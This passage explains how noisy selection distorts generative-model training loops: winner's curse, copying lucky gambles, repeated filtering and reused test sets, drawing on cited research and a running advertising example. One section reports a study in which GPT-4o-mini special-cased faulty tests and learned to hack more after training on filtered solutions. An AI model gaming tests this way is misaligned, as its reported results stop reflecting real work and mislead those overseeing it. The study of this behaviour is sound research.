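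Antipov and Doerr explain that a stored lucky score does little harm if the search can soon produce a solution whose true quality matches it. This requires new solutions to vary more than the noise does. With 1,000 views, the shop doesn't meet this condition, because luck varies twice as much as true quality. Only about one advertisement in 20,000 has a true click rate of 4.06% or more, so the stored winner would nearly always lose its place to a luckier advertisement rather than to one whose true rate matched the score.

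Developers can also use old scores as labels. The shop might train the generator on all fifty advertisements, each labeled with its measured click rate, and then request one with a measured rate of 4.06%. The generator would imitate advertisements that got this score, whose true rates average 3.21%.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck* that more data doesn't solve this problem. Their simplest example has a safe action that always pays 1, a gamble that pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and a third action that never pays exactly 1. They train a model on random past choices, each labelled with its payoff, and then ask it for a payoff of 1. Two-thirds of the past choices with that label were safe and one-third were gambles, so the model copies that mix and earns −0.17 on average. Their remedy is to group similar sequences of actions and label each sequence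 with its group's average payoff. In their tests, this raised the best average result from −0.02 to 1.0, the maximum, in the gambling task and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

### Traits that nobody selected

Distillation copies whole outputs, so traits that don't affect the score can spread along with those that do. Suppose that 80% of question-led advertisements contain an emoji, compared with 20% of the others, and that emojis have no effect on clicks. When the share of question-led advertisements rises from 20% to 45%, the share of all advertisements with an emoji rises from 32% to 47%. The covariance in the Price equation can be positive even when a trait doesn't cause success. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) points out that a trait can spread because some third factor raises both the trait and the chance of success. Unlike drift, this kind of change remains even with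 unlimited winners.

In a more worrying case, the unselected trait is a way of reasoning. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems and the tests for its code. One test in each problem was wrong, so code could pass them all only by treating that case specially, which they called a hack. They added an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and 28% of the model's solutions were hacks.

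For each problem, they generated ten solutions, used a language model to identify the hacks, and kept one honest solution if there was one. This left just 146 examples. They then deleted the instruction from the examples and trained GPT-4o-mini on them. On new problems of the same type, the model hacked significantly more often than before, although none of its training examples contained a hack. When they left the instruction in the examples, training reduced hacking.

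They attribute the increase to the reasoning the model wrote before its code. Half of the training examples mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. The filter removed solutions with hacks in the final code but left this reasoning in.

The win-probability formula alone cannot explain the result. Hacks had a win probability of zero, so their share should have fallen to zero. The model seems to have learned a habit of thinking about tests, which then led to hacks on new problems. This effect belongs in the second term of the Price equation, which covers changes that happen during copying.

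Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, though, hacking was higher than after training with the instruction left in. A model can pick up traits from hidden statistical patterns in text written by a copy of itself, which is called subliminal learning. These results help rule that out as the explanation, because subliminal learning generally does not carry over to a different base model. It may still have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the increase was largest.

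One commenter suggested that the filter had mostly kept problems that were hard to hack, so the examples rewarded talking about hacks without writing them. The researchers replied that with ten attempts they could often find an honest solution even to problems that invited hacking. Another commenter suspected that some hacks had slipped through. The researchers had read many of the examples themselves and removed two or three missed hacks. They had also seen the same effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

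Two other criticisms are stronger. The post says that the honest examples produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. It also says that ordinary training kept the instruction in place, which may have taught the model to hack only when told to. The experiment also didn't include training on the code without the reasoning, which would have tested the proposed cause directly. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable.

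Every selected solution was honest, so no lucky score played a part and the experiment isolates the effect of copying. The extra reasoning about tests came from the deleted instruction. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models game their tests.

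## Why copying lucky winners teaches gambling

Luck often affects some outputs' scores more than others. An advertisement built on a risky joke may spread widely or fall flat, while a plain list of prices gets about the same response every time. The argument that luck only slows learning relies on luck affecting every output equally. When it doesn't, keeping only the highest-scoring outputs can make the generator worse on average, even if the test is fair and the data are unlimited.

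### A strict cut-off favours variable outputs

Suppose half of a generator's outputs are safe and always score 1. The other half are gambles that score 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so they average 0.5. The generator's average score is 0.75.

In a large batch, 5% of the outputs are gambles that happened to succeed. If the developer keeps the top 5%, these are the only winners. A safe output has no chance of winning, so its new share under the win-probability formula is zero. The next generation contains only gambles, and its average falls from 0.75 to 0.5. More rounds can't repair this, because the generator no longer produces safe outputs to select.

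A looser cut-off gives a very different result:

| Share of outputs kept | Gambles among the winners | Average of the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.88 |
| 55% | 9% | 0.95 |

Every row has the same number of lucky gambles, and the looser cut-offs add safe outputs to them. If the developer keeps more than 55%, gambles that earned nothing start to be included, and the average falls again.

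Continuous scores produce the same effect more gradually. Suppose the shop's plain advertisements have a true click rate of 3%, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Its joke advertisements average 2.75%, but their noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. With a pass mark of 3%, the plain advertisements pass more often, 50% of the time against 40%. Above a pass mark of 3.25%, the jokes pass more often. At 4%, a joke passes 11% of the time and a plain advertisement 2%, and at 4.5% a joke is about thirty times as likely to pass. *A normative theory of luck* connects this pattern with a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which winning against many competitors takes excessive risk rather than merit.

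### Weighting outputs by their scores

The developer could instead train on every output and weight each one in proportion to its score. A safe output then has a weight of 1 and a gamble has an average weight of 0.5, so two-thirds of the next generation are safe and the average score rises from 0.75 to 0.83. A second round raises it to 0.90. A gamble that succeeds still gets five times the weight of a safe output, but the nine in ten that fail get none.

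Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this kind of training can't reduce the average score. The proof starts from pass/fail outcomes, where copying the winners changes the pass rate by

relative improvement = (standard deviation of pass chances ÷ average pass chance)².

The standard deviation here is of the outputs' average scores, with each average taken over that output's luck. The result follows from the win-probability formula, because with a pass/fail test an output's win probability is its average score. A filter that keeps every pass therefore doesn't teach gambling, as long as a pass is what the developers want.

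Russo extends the guarantee to graded scores by rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1 and keeping each output with a probability equal to its score. On average, this is the same as weighting by score. In the example, the average earnings of the two kinds have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the formula gives an improvement of (0.25/0.75)², or one-ninth. This raises the mean from 0.75 to 0.83, as before.

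The main disadvantage of proportional weighting is slow progress when the outputs differ little. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and are chosen equally often. One round of copying successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. For the shop whose true click rates average 3% with a standard deviation of 0.27 points, proportional weighting would raise the average to only 3.02%. Keeping the top 10% after 1,000 views each raised it to 3.21%. The strict cut-off did no harm there because equal views exposed every output to the same amount of luck.

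Proportional weighting also depends on where the scale starts. If every output in the gambling example earned 10 more, the safe share would rise from 50% to only 51%. The method couldn't use negative scores, such as losses on a campaign, without adjusting them first.

Russo's formula shows when a cut-off works better than proportional weighting. A cut-off multiplies the improvement from proportional weighting by two factors: how much more the win probabilities vary than the average scores, each relative to its mean, and the correlation between win probabilities and average scores. In the gambling example, the 5% cut-off makes the relative variation three times as large, but the correlation is −1, so the average falls by 0.25 instead of rising by 0.083.

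Russo illustrates the trade-off with 100 options that score between 0 and 1. One averages 0.9 and usually scores close to that. The other 99 average 0.5 but tend to score near 0 or 1. Moderately high cut-offs work better than proportional weighting here. At a cut-off of 0.8, the best option passes 92% of the time and a typical other option about 30%. But at 0.99, the best option passes only 1.5% of the time and a typical other option 6%, so training would move the model away from the best option.

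These results assume exact copying and unlimited data. With a small batch, proportional weighting can still go wrong by chance, because a single lucky gamble may carry much of the total weight.

### Why more data doesn't help

Paster and colleagues gave an early account of this problem for learned policies, which are rules for choosing actions. In their gambling task, a model asked for a payoff of 1 copies the past choices that earned 1, which include one gamble for every two safe choices. The model was trained to learn this ratio, so more records only make its estimate more precise. The records of choices that earned 1 exclude the losing gambles, so the gamble appears to win every time.

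They prove that such a model can reach a goal reliably if and only if each action leads to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, in the records that met the goal as in the full data. A payoff of 1 fails this condition because the gamble paid off 100% of the time in the selected records but 50% of the time in the full data. The goal of choosing the safe action meets the condition because selecting for that action doesn't change any odds. The theorem assumes that the model has learned the exact probabilities in its data, and it covers whether the model achieves the requested goal, not whether that goal was a good one.

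The researchers also tested two games. In Connect Four, where a player tries to get four pieces in a row, the opponent neglected the rightmost column 20% of the time. Some of the recorded players always used that column, which could win if the opponent didn't block it. In a simplified version of 2048, the model earned 1 for making a 128 tile and nothing otherwise. The ordinary model did not improve when the researchers increased the 2048 data from 5% of the records to all 5 million steps.

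Even a small amount of randomness can teach a model to gamble. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a sure payoff slightly below 1 and a tiny chance of exactly 1. If the sure payoff is 0.99 and the chance is 1%, a model asked for a payoff of 1 always takes the gamble and earns 0.01 on average. Requesting 0.99 would solve this case, but the user has to know which payoff to request. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove closely related limits for training on the top fraction of records, the method most like the shop's.

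### Copying average results instead

ESPER, the remedy in Paster and colleagues' paper, labels records with group averages, so the groups themselves must not depend on luck. One network sorts the records into groups. A second network uses the group label to predict how the world will respond to an action. Training penalises the first network if the label improves these predictions, as a label that reveals lucky events would. Training also rewards labels that help predict the player's actions, since otherwise the first network could avoid the penalty by putting every record in one group.

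These are the best average payoffs over three training runs, with 1 as the maximum. Conservative Q-learning, the comparison method, estimates the future payoff of each action:

| Task | Request for a single payoff | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the ordinary model is uncertain, because the paper's discussion instead gives the model's best average as 0.2, or about 60% wins. ESPER did better whichever figure is right. But it needs a reasonably accurate model of how the world responds, and its results vary with the training settings and the groups it finds.

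*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections to ESPER. ESPER handles chance in what happens next but not in the payoff itself, and it gives the same label to very different strategies with the same average payoff, so the model may blend them. The paper's alternative gives each record a label that contains no information about either kind of chance, estimates the average payoff for each label, and requests the label with the highest estimate. The paper opens with a choice between a sure 10 and a 1% chance of 100. Requesting the highest observed payoff picks the gamble, which pays 1 on average.

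One test by Yang and colleagues shows how much the result of copying winners depends on whether training is repeated. A good option pays 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the records, while a bad option pays 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Wins from each option make up 9% of all records, so a model that copies winners chooses the two equally often. It earns 0.5 on average, compared with 0.18 for the recorded players and 0.9 for always choosing the good option. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure. If the developer could collect new data from the trained model and retrain it on the winners, the average would reach 0.82 after the second round and 0.89 after the third. The payoff is pass/fail, so Russo's guarantee applies in each round.

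The problem is now standard textbook material. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, equates it with an older "optimism bias" in methods that treat planning as inference. These methods infer which actions would accompany success, as if the planner also controlled luck.

For the shop, the simplest equivalent of ESPER is to average several trials of each advertisement before selecting. Strict selection needs many trials. In the gambling example, if the developer tries each output ten times and keeps the top 5% by average, about three-quarters of the winners are still gambles, because a gamble needs only three successes in ten to beat a safe output. With 100 trials each, fewer than 1% of the winners are gambles, so enough repetition does fix the errors in a problem this simple. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), which simulates scientists who imitate successful colleagues,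 argues that better evaluation can't in principle fix the errors caused by selecting on noisy success, and that may hold for open-ended research.

### When the top scorers are not the best

The top scorer of fifty is usually still the best choice if all the scores are equally noisy, but when some are noisier than others, a higher score can be a sign of lower quality.

Suppose the shop shows half of its advertisements to 16,000 people each and the other half to only 250. True click rates again average 3% with a standard deviation of 0.27 points, and both quality and luck follow normal distributions. If the shop ignores the number of views, a measured rate predicts the following true rate on average:

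| Measured click rate | Chance that it came from the small test | Expected true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.27% | 28% | 3.16% |
| 3.54% | 54% | 3.21% |
| 3.81% | 88% | 3.12% |
| 4.08% | 99% | 3.07% |

Beyond a certain point, a higher score is mostly a sign that the test was unreliable. The shop can correct for this because it knows how many people saw each advertisement. This is harder when the source of the extra variation is hidden.

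Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, study markets where early success leads to more success. For example, a song on the charts can climb higher because more people hear it there. Extreme success therefore suggests that the performer was in such a market and had early luck, so the very top performers can have less skill on average than those just below them. Warwick Business School's *why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy* gives the example of Microsoft, whose early luck included an introduction to IBM's chairman.

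The result holds only if the strength of this feedback differs between performers enough to outweigh their differences in skill. If everyone faced the same feedback, a better outcome would normally still indicate higher skill. *A normative theory of luck* reports some evidence from pop music, based on 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single, while acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th place had the best predicted next result. This fits the theory, although a drop in chart position could also have other causes, such as less promotion.

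The shop would face this problem if it tested advertisements on a social network that shows popular posts to more people. A few early clicks could then determine which joke wins, and the generator would learn to write posts that sometimes become popular.

Repeated elimination can have a similar effect. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that the survivors' average skill can rise and then fall, even in a model where skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

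### Risk-taking among laboratories

*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) simulates a process closer to the generator's loop, in which successful research methods spread because successful laboratories train more of the next generation. Each simulation starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be conservative or risk-taking. Conservative projects succeed 80% of the time and earn 1 unit of credit. Risky projects succeed less often but earn more, and the chance of success differs between laboratories. In each of 1,000 rounds, the oldest laboratory in a random sample closes, and the one with the most accumulated credit in another sample founds a new laboratory of its own type.

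Risk-taking spread even when its average payoff was lower. In one set of simulations, risk-taking and conservative types won equally often when a risky project had an expected payoff of 0.5 and a conservative one had 0.8. When the expected payoffs were about equal, risk-taking won every time. Larger samples also favoured risk-taking because they increased competition, so that only the very top laboratories reproduced. This goes against the philosopher Kyle Stanford's suggestion that competition makes science more cautious. O'Connor notes that both could be true, since individual scientists may respond to competition by taking fewer risks while the selection of laboratories favours risk-taking.

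Selection partly favored laboratories that were good at taking risks, not just lucky ones. At the point where the two types were evenly matched, the best risky laboratories succeeded 18% of the time and earned 10 units per success, for an average of 1.8 per project. About three in ten risky laboratories had a higher expected payoff than a conservative one. The earlier example differs because every gamble in it is equally bad.

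This is why inheritance matters in the model. O'Connor varies the probability that a new risky laboratory inherits its parent's chance of success instead of drawing a fresh one. With a payoff of 7 per success, risk-taking tended to win if new risky laboratories usually inherited that chance, and conservative science tended to win otherwise. Inheritance wasn't strictly necessary, though, because the evenly matched case with a payoff of 10 had none. O'Connor presents the simulations as showing what selection could do, not what has happened in real science.

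These laboratories accumulate credit over their whole lives, which averages out some of their luck, but a developer may select a generator's output after a single trial. That makes it easier for a bad gamble to spread, even if nothing that made it succeed can be passed on.

### When extremes are the goal

Sometimes a developer is right to prefer gambles. In drug discovery, a company may reasonably accept a thousand useless molecules to get one that cures a disease, because it can discard the failures and manufacture the success. O'Connor notes that the US National Institutes of Health funds high-risk research for a similar reason.

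Suppose a developer will draw fifty outputs and use only the best. If all are safe, the best is worth 1. If all are gambles, the chance that at least one earns 5 is 99.5%. The generator that averages 0.5 is then far more useful than the one that averages 1, but only if an output that earned 5 once will do so again. A molecule that truly blocks a virus will still block it next week, so molecules differ in real quality. But if a joke advertisement won because a celebrity happened to share it, the shop can expect it to earn only 0.5 the next time it runs.

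Failures also have to do little harm. A company can discard a molecule that does nothing in a test tube, but a shop that publishes fifty risky jokes can't take back the ones that offended its customers.

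## Repeated rounds: when errors accumulate and when they average out

When the shop repeats its loop, last round's luck has shaped the generator that makes the new batch. Whether the errors build up depends mainly on whether each new test has new random errors or repeats the old ones.

### Four rounds of the shop's test

In the shop's example, true quality has a standard deviation of 1 unit (0.27 percentage points of click rate), luck has a standard deviation of 2 units, and the shop keeps the top 10%. Suppose that after each round, the true quality of the generator's advertisements is again normally distributed, with the same mean and variance as that of the winners.

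The mean then rises by the reliability times the measured margin, as in a single round. The variance falls, because the winners are more alike than the batch they came from. Keeping the top 10% of a normal distribution removes 83% of the variance in scores, but only the part of true quality that shows up in the scores shrinks with them. This gives

new variance of the target = old variance × (1 − 0.83 × reliability).

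After the first round, the variance is 1 × (1 − 0.83 × 0.20), or about 0.83. Luck doesn't shrink, because it comes from the people who happen to see each advertisement, and the next test reaches different people. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Round | Spread of true quality | Measured margin | True gain | Winners' measured click rate | True average of the next batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
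| 1 | 1.00 | 3.92 | 0.78 | 4.06% | 3.21% |
| 2 | 0.91 | 3.86 | 0.67 | 4.25% | 3.39% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.81 | 0.58 | 4.42% | 3.55% |
| 4 | 0.79 | 3.77 | 0.51 | 4.57% | 3.69% |

By the fourth round, the true gain has fallen by a third, but the measured margin has fallen by only 4%. Selection shrinks the real differences between candidates but not the noise in their scores, so a shop that tracked only its winners' margins would hardly notice that progress was slowing.

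The inflation doesn't accumulate from round to round, though. The winners' measured rate is too high by about the same amount in every round, 0.85 to 0.88 points, because the generator learns from the winners' texts but not their scores, and the shop tests each new batch afresh. The shop could still overestimate its progress by adding the four measured margins together, which would predict a click rate of 7.15% instead of 3.69%. The average score of each whole batch before selection is a better record of progress because it has no winner's curse, although a marathon week could still distort it.

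The loss of gain from noisy selection also partly averages out over repeated rounds. After one round, selecting with the noisy test produces 45% of the gain from selecting with a perfect test. This rises to 88% after four rounds, and after five the noisy test is slightly ahead. Selecting with the perfect test removes 83% of the real variety in the first round, which soon leaves little to select from.

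That last result assumes a normal distribution. If the generator instead copied the exact mix of its winners, four rounds with a perfect test would leave only the best 0.01% of the original advertisements, which average 3.96 units above the starting mean. With the noisy test, the gain would be about two-thirds as large. Either way, noise reduces the shop's gain by a smaller share over several rounds than in one.

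### Small differences in pass rates multiply

The odds rule for pass/fail tests compounds over several rounds:

new odds = starting odds × (pass rate of good outputs ÷ pass rate of bad outputs)^rounds.

Suppose that 10% of a model's solutions are good, and that the test passes 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. This is a poor test, so only 14% of solutions are good after one round. But the odds that a solution is good grow by half each round, so the share of good solutions reaches 46% after five rounds and about 86% after ten. A bad kind of solution often passes once, but it has to pass every round, so its disadvantage compounds. If the test instead passed 40% of the good solutions and 60% of the bad ones, the same compounding would leave only 0.2% of solutions good after ten rounds.

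Rad and colleagues derived their similar result, that the sign of the difference between the two pass rates sets the destination of learning and noise only its speed, for GRPO. Their Python experiment used about 10,000 problems, with eight attempts per problem and five training runs per setting, and changed some of the test results at random. The model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training, and these are the results afterwards:

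| Good solutions that pass | Bad solutions that pass | Difference | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The order matches the theory's prediction, but two details fit less well. A slightly misleading test destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, while a clearly helpful one added only two or three points in the same time. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the system cut off and marked wrong even when they might have been right.

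Between the two settings with a difference of 0.3, rejecting good solutions did less harm than accepting bad ones. The gap would be even larger with a simple filter, because a test that passes no bad solutions leaves only good winners, however many good ones it misses. Rad and colleagues present the comparison as support for their equations, but the equations' long-run rates imply the opposite. They predict that the share of bad solutions eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time if every good solution passes, but only in inverse proportion to training time if some fail.

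The theory also assumes that, for a given problem, all bad solutions share one chance of passing and all good solutions share another. The experiment guaranteed this by changing results at random. Real tests miss some kinds of errors more often than others, so bad outputs with those errors can spread even if the test works well on average.

Noise can change the final result in another way. Developers often keep a model close to its starting point, either by penalizing large changes or by mixing original data into each round. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty the model settles somewhere between its starting point and perfection, and that a noisier test leaves it closer to the start. Mixing has a similar effect. Suppose half of each round's training texts are winners and the other half come from the original mix, in which 10% are good. The share of good solutions then settles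 at 55% with a perfect test, but at only 16% with the test that passes 60% of good and 40% of bad solutions.

### What repeated filtering converges to

If luck is new in each round, the long-run result depends on what the test consistently favours. Ferbach and colleagues prove this for users who choose among pictures. In each round, the pictures' average appeal rises by at least an amount proportional to the variance in appeal. Appeal has an upper limit, so the average can't keep rising forever, and the variance must shrink to zero. The generator ends up producing only the most appealing kinds of picture it could make at the start, even if the other kinds were only slightly less appealing.

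They demonstrated this with a generator of small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and ships. In each of ten rounds, it made 50,000 pictures and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the score was an image classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate the output. The researchers then used a seemingly neutral score, the probability the classifier gave to its top class. The class shares still drifted apart, because these probabilities are higher for some classes than others.

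When the training data also included real photographs, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose before levelling off. There is a proof that mixing in real data keeps the generator near the original data, but when each selected picture is chosen from four, the proof applies only if selected pictures make up less than a quarter of the training data.

Some training methods reduce variety even among equally good solutions. A simple filter gives these solutions the same win probability, so their relative shares stay the same apart from random drift. Rad and colleagues find that GRPO instead increases the share of whichever good solution was most common at the start, until that solution crowds out the other good ones.

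A test may also favour outputs near a particular value instead of the highest possible score. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a verifier, either a person or another model, that accepts or rejects each generated example. Their theorem concerns linear regression, where the generator is a set of estimated coefficients. The generator creates data from these coefficients, the verifier rejects points too far from what the verifier's own estimates predict, and the generator refits its coefficients to the rest. Apart from sampling noise, each round reduces the generator's expected distance from the verifier's estimates by at least a fixed fraction. If the number of accepted points keeps growing, the generator converges to the verifier's estimates, whether or not they are right. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't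 change the final estimates.

This can make the first rounds misleading. Suppose headlines work best at 9 words, the shop's editor prefers 12, and the generator starts with an average of 4. If each round closes half the gap to the editor's preference, the average length goes from 4 to 8, 10, 11 and 11.5 words. The first round reduces the error from 5 words to 1, but by the fourth round the error has grown to 2.5. A developer who stopped measuring after two rounds would conclude that the editor's filter works well.

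Yi and colleagues found the predicted behaviour in a regression simulation of 60 rounds, where a biased verifier drew the generator to the verifier's wrong estimates. They also trained a generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on selections from its own output. A classifier trained to tell real images from generated ones selected the most realistic 10% of each digit. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the best generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of one trained on 60,000 real images. But the classifier had learned from those 60,000 images, so its selections passed on information that the generator had never seen directly. With classifiers trained on fewer real images, quality levelled off early or got worse.

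In another test, a small language model wrote news summaries and trained on the ones that best matched human-written summaries, repeating this for 15 rounds. It improved and then levelled off. This fits the theorem but doesn't confirm it, since a model can stop improving for many reasons. According to the paper, the 500 starting images limited the variety of the digits, and the theorem assumes a single true set of coefficients, which may not exist for language.

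### Luck that lasts

So far, each round has brought new luck. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows what can happen when luck persists. It simulates 50 firms, each equally likely to have a skill of 0 or 1. A firm's performance is its skill plus its luck. In each period, the worst-performing 10% of firms close, and new firms with random skill and luck replace them. The surviving firms keep the same skill and luck, and nobody copies them.

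If every firm gets new luck in each period, the share of skilled firms keeps rising, even when luck follows a long-tailed distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. If each firm instead keeps the luck it started with, the share still rises when luck is normally distributed. When luck is long-tailed, the share rises at first and then falls back to nearly 50%, and firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

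The reason is that surviving a long time requires an extreme performance, and with long-tailed luck an extreme performance is weak evidence of skill. For the distribution in their simulation, a firm with a performance of 2 has a 71% chance of being skilled. This falls to 55% at 10 and 50.5% at 100, because one unit of skill makes almost no difference to a value that large. With normally distributed luck, a performance of 10 would make skill almost certain.

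If a firm's luck is redrawn each period, the firm has to pass many separate tests, whereas with fixed luck it passes the same test again and again. Luck can cause the problem without being completely fixed. When Denrell and colleagues let luck accumulate, adding a new random amount each period, the share of skilled firms still fell eventually if enough firms closed per period.

The shop's loop avoids this problem as long as it tests new advertisements on new people. The problem remains when a loop keeps old scores in an archive or when its test has a systematic error.

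### Scoring every round on the same questions

Developers often score each new version of an AI system on the same small set of questions. Luck then carries over from one round to the next, because a version that happens to suit those questions will suit them again.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in loops in which a language model rewrites its own instruction for a task. The model's weights don't change, so these loops have no distillation step. In each of a run's 20 rounds, the model sees its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores these versions on a fixed set of questions and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction.

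The researchers also tested the instructions on 600 held-out questions, which played no part in selection. They wrote down their hypotheses and design before the main study began, and ran every setting eight times. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types, sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types, and school mathematics. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The overestimate in this table is the final score on the selection questions minus the accuracy on the held-out ones, and all figures are in percentage points:

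| Task and model | Overestimate with 16 questions | Overestimate with 256 questions | True gain with 16 questions | True gain with 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types, 1.5B | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| Question types, 7B | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Bank messages, 1.5B | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| School mathematics, 1.5B | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The loops overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On the bank messages, the score on 16 questions rose by 12.5 points even though the instructions had become slightly worse. Using 256 questions instead of 16 clearly improved the final instructions only for sorting questions into types.

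The overestimate grew more and more slowly over the rounds. Relative to the starting instruction, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds with 16 questions, 11.8 in rounds four to ten, and 13.6 after that. Hu and Tang suggest that an effect they call lock-in slows the growth. Suppose the current instruction truly answers 60% of questions correctly but got 12 of the 16, or 75%. A new version that truly answers 65% needs at least 13 to replace it, and if its luck were independent, it would do so only 13% of the time. As in the shop's archive of old scores, this blocks some real improvements along with many versions that are no better but would otherwise have won by luck.

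Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it. With 16 questions, the measured benefit of changes adopted in the first round was too high by 9.1 points on average, almost exactly what a model of the winner's curse predicted. For changes that replaced an instruction already selected on the same questions, it was too high by 5.2 points. The model, which assumes new questions each time, predicted 9.7. It is less clear how many real improvements lock-in blocked. In the later rounds of an earlier set of runs, 14% of new versions seemed slightly better on the held-out questions, but by less than 1.8 points, which is within the measurement error.

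Using new questions in every round would remove lock-in, but it could also make the loop worse. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the instruction they would replace, so each new test would give another worse version a chance to score higher by luck. Suppose every new version is 5 points worse than the current one, the measured difference has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the loop tests one version per round. A new version would then be adopted 16% of the time, and the adopted versions would seem 2.6 points better on average. Over 20 rounds, the loop would record about three improvements, but actual performance would fall by about 16 points.

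Hu and Tang tried new questions only in a small early experiment, with one task, 64 questions per round and three runs. With new questions, the loops adopted twice as many changes as with reused ones, but the true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The loops with new questions also had fewer valid versions to choose from, so this comparison is weak evidence. Still, it shows why fresh evaluation can keep scores unbiased without improving every decision. The shop example avoids this problem because its new advertisements are as good on average as the generator that wrote them, whereas most of the edits in Hu and Tang's experiment did harm.

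Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules for adopting changes: requiring a statistically significant improvement, requiring the winner to succeed again on a separate half of the questions, and setting a threshold from earlier trial runs. In single decisions with 16 fresh questions, the threshold beat the simple rule by 0.77 points per decision, mostly by adopting far fewer changes. Over complete runs with 16 reused questions, the threshold finished 2.1 points behind the simple rule and the confirmation rule finished 1.6 points behind, though neither difference was statistically significant. The significance test did much worse on question types, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one, because it also rejected nearly all the useful early changes.

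A separate audit measured progress more accurately. The researchers scored only the starting instruction and the current one, using 64 questions that had played no part in selection. This required 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 questions uses to choose between versions. The loops' own reports were too high by 10.8 points on average, with a typical error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. The average true gain was only 6.2 points, though, so an audit of this size can expose a large false gain but can't reliably detect a small real one. Detecting a small gain reliably would take a few hundred questions.

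The problem also occurs with competent starting instructions and with methods more complex than these simple loops. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from a competent instruction and used 16 questions, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on question types and 11.7 on bank messages, but the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 16 questions, GEPA, a widely used program for improving instructions, had a reported gain of 45.0 points on question types and a true gain of 18.5. With 256 questions and the same budget, its reported gain was accurate to within about two points, but the true gain was no larger. The smaller set had let GEPA collect 91 candidate programs instead of 9, which apparently made up for the worse measurements.

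Because the model's weights don't change, these experiments show how a reused test distorts selection, but not what a generator would learn from the winners. They apply most directly to developers who repeatedly use the same questions to choose between versions of a system.

### Self-training compared with an untrained copy

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, studied loops that do change the weights. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own solutions to mathematics problems. One version kept solutions that matched the answer key, as in *STaR*, and another kept solutions that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts. For comparison, they also trained a version on a stronger model's solutions. They ran an untrained copy through the same evaluations, so any change in its results had to be measurement error.

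The untrained copy answered the same 200 problems twice. It appeared to learn 6 that it got right only the second time, and to forget 9 that it got right only the first time. The researchers had used the setting that should make a model give the same answer every time, but the answers still varied, mostly because the system processed many requests together.

A common measure of new ability was also misleading. It counts the problems that a model never solved in many attempts before training but solved at least once afterwards. The untrained copy failed all of its first 128 attempts at each of 25 competition problems, then solved 7 of those problems in the next 128 attempts at each. This is regression to the mean, because the model had been unlucky on some of them the first time.

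Requiring two successes instead of one reduced the false gains but did not eliminate them. Xu and colleagues therefore combined eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model, totaling 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested whether each problem's success rate had risen significantly above this baseline. The test found no improvements when applied to the untrained copy.

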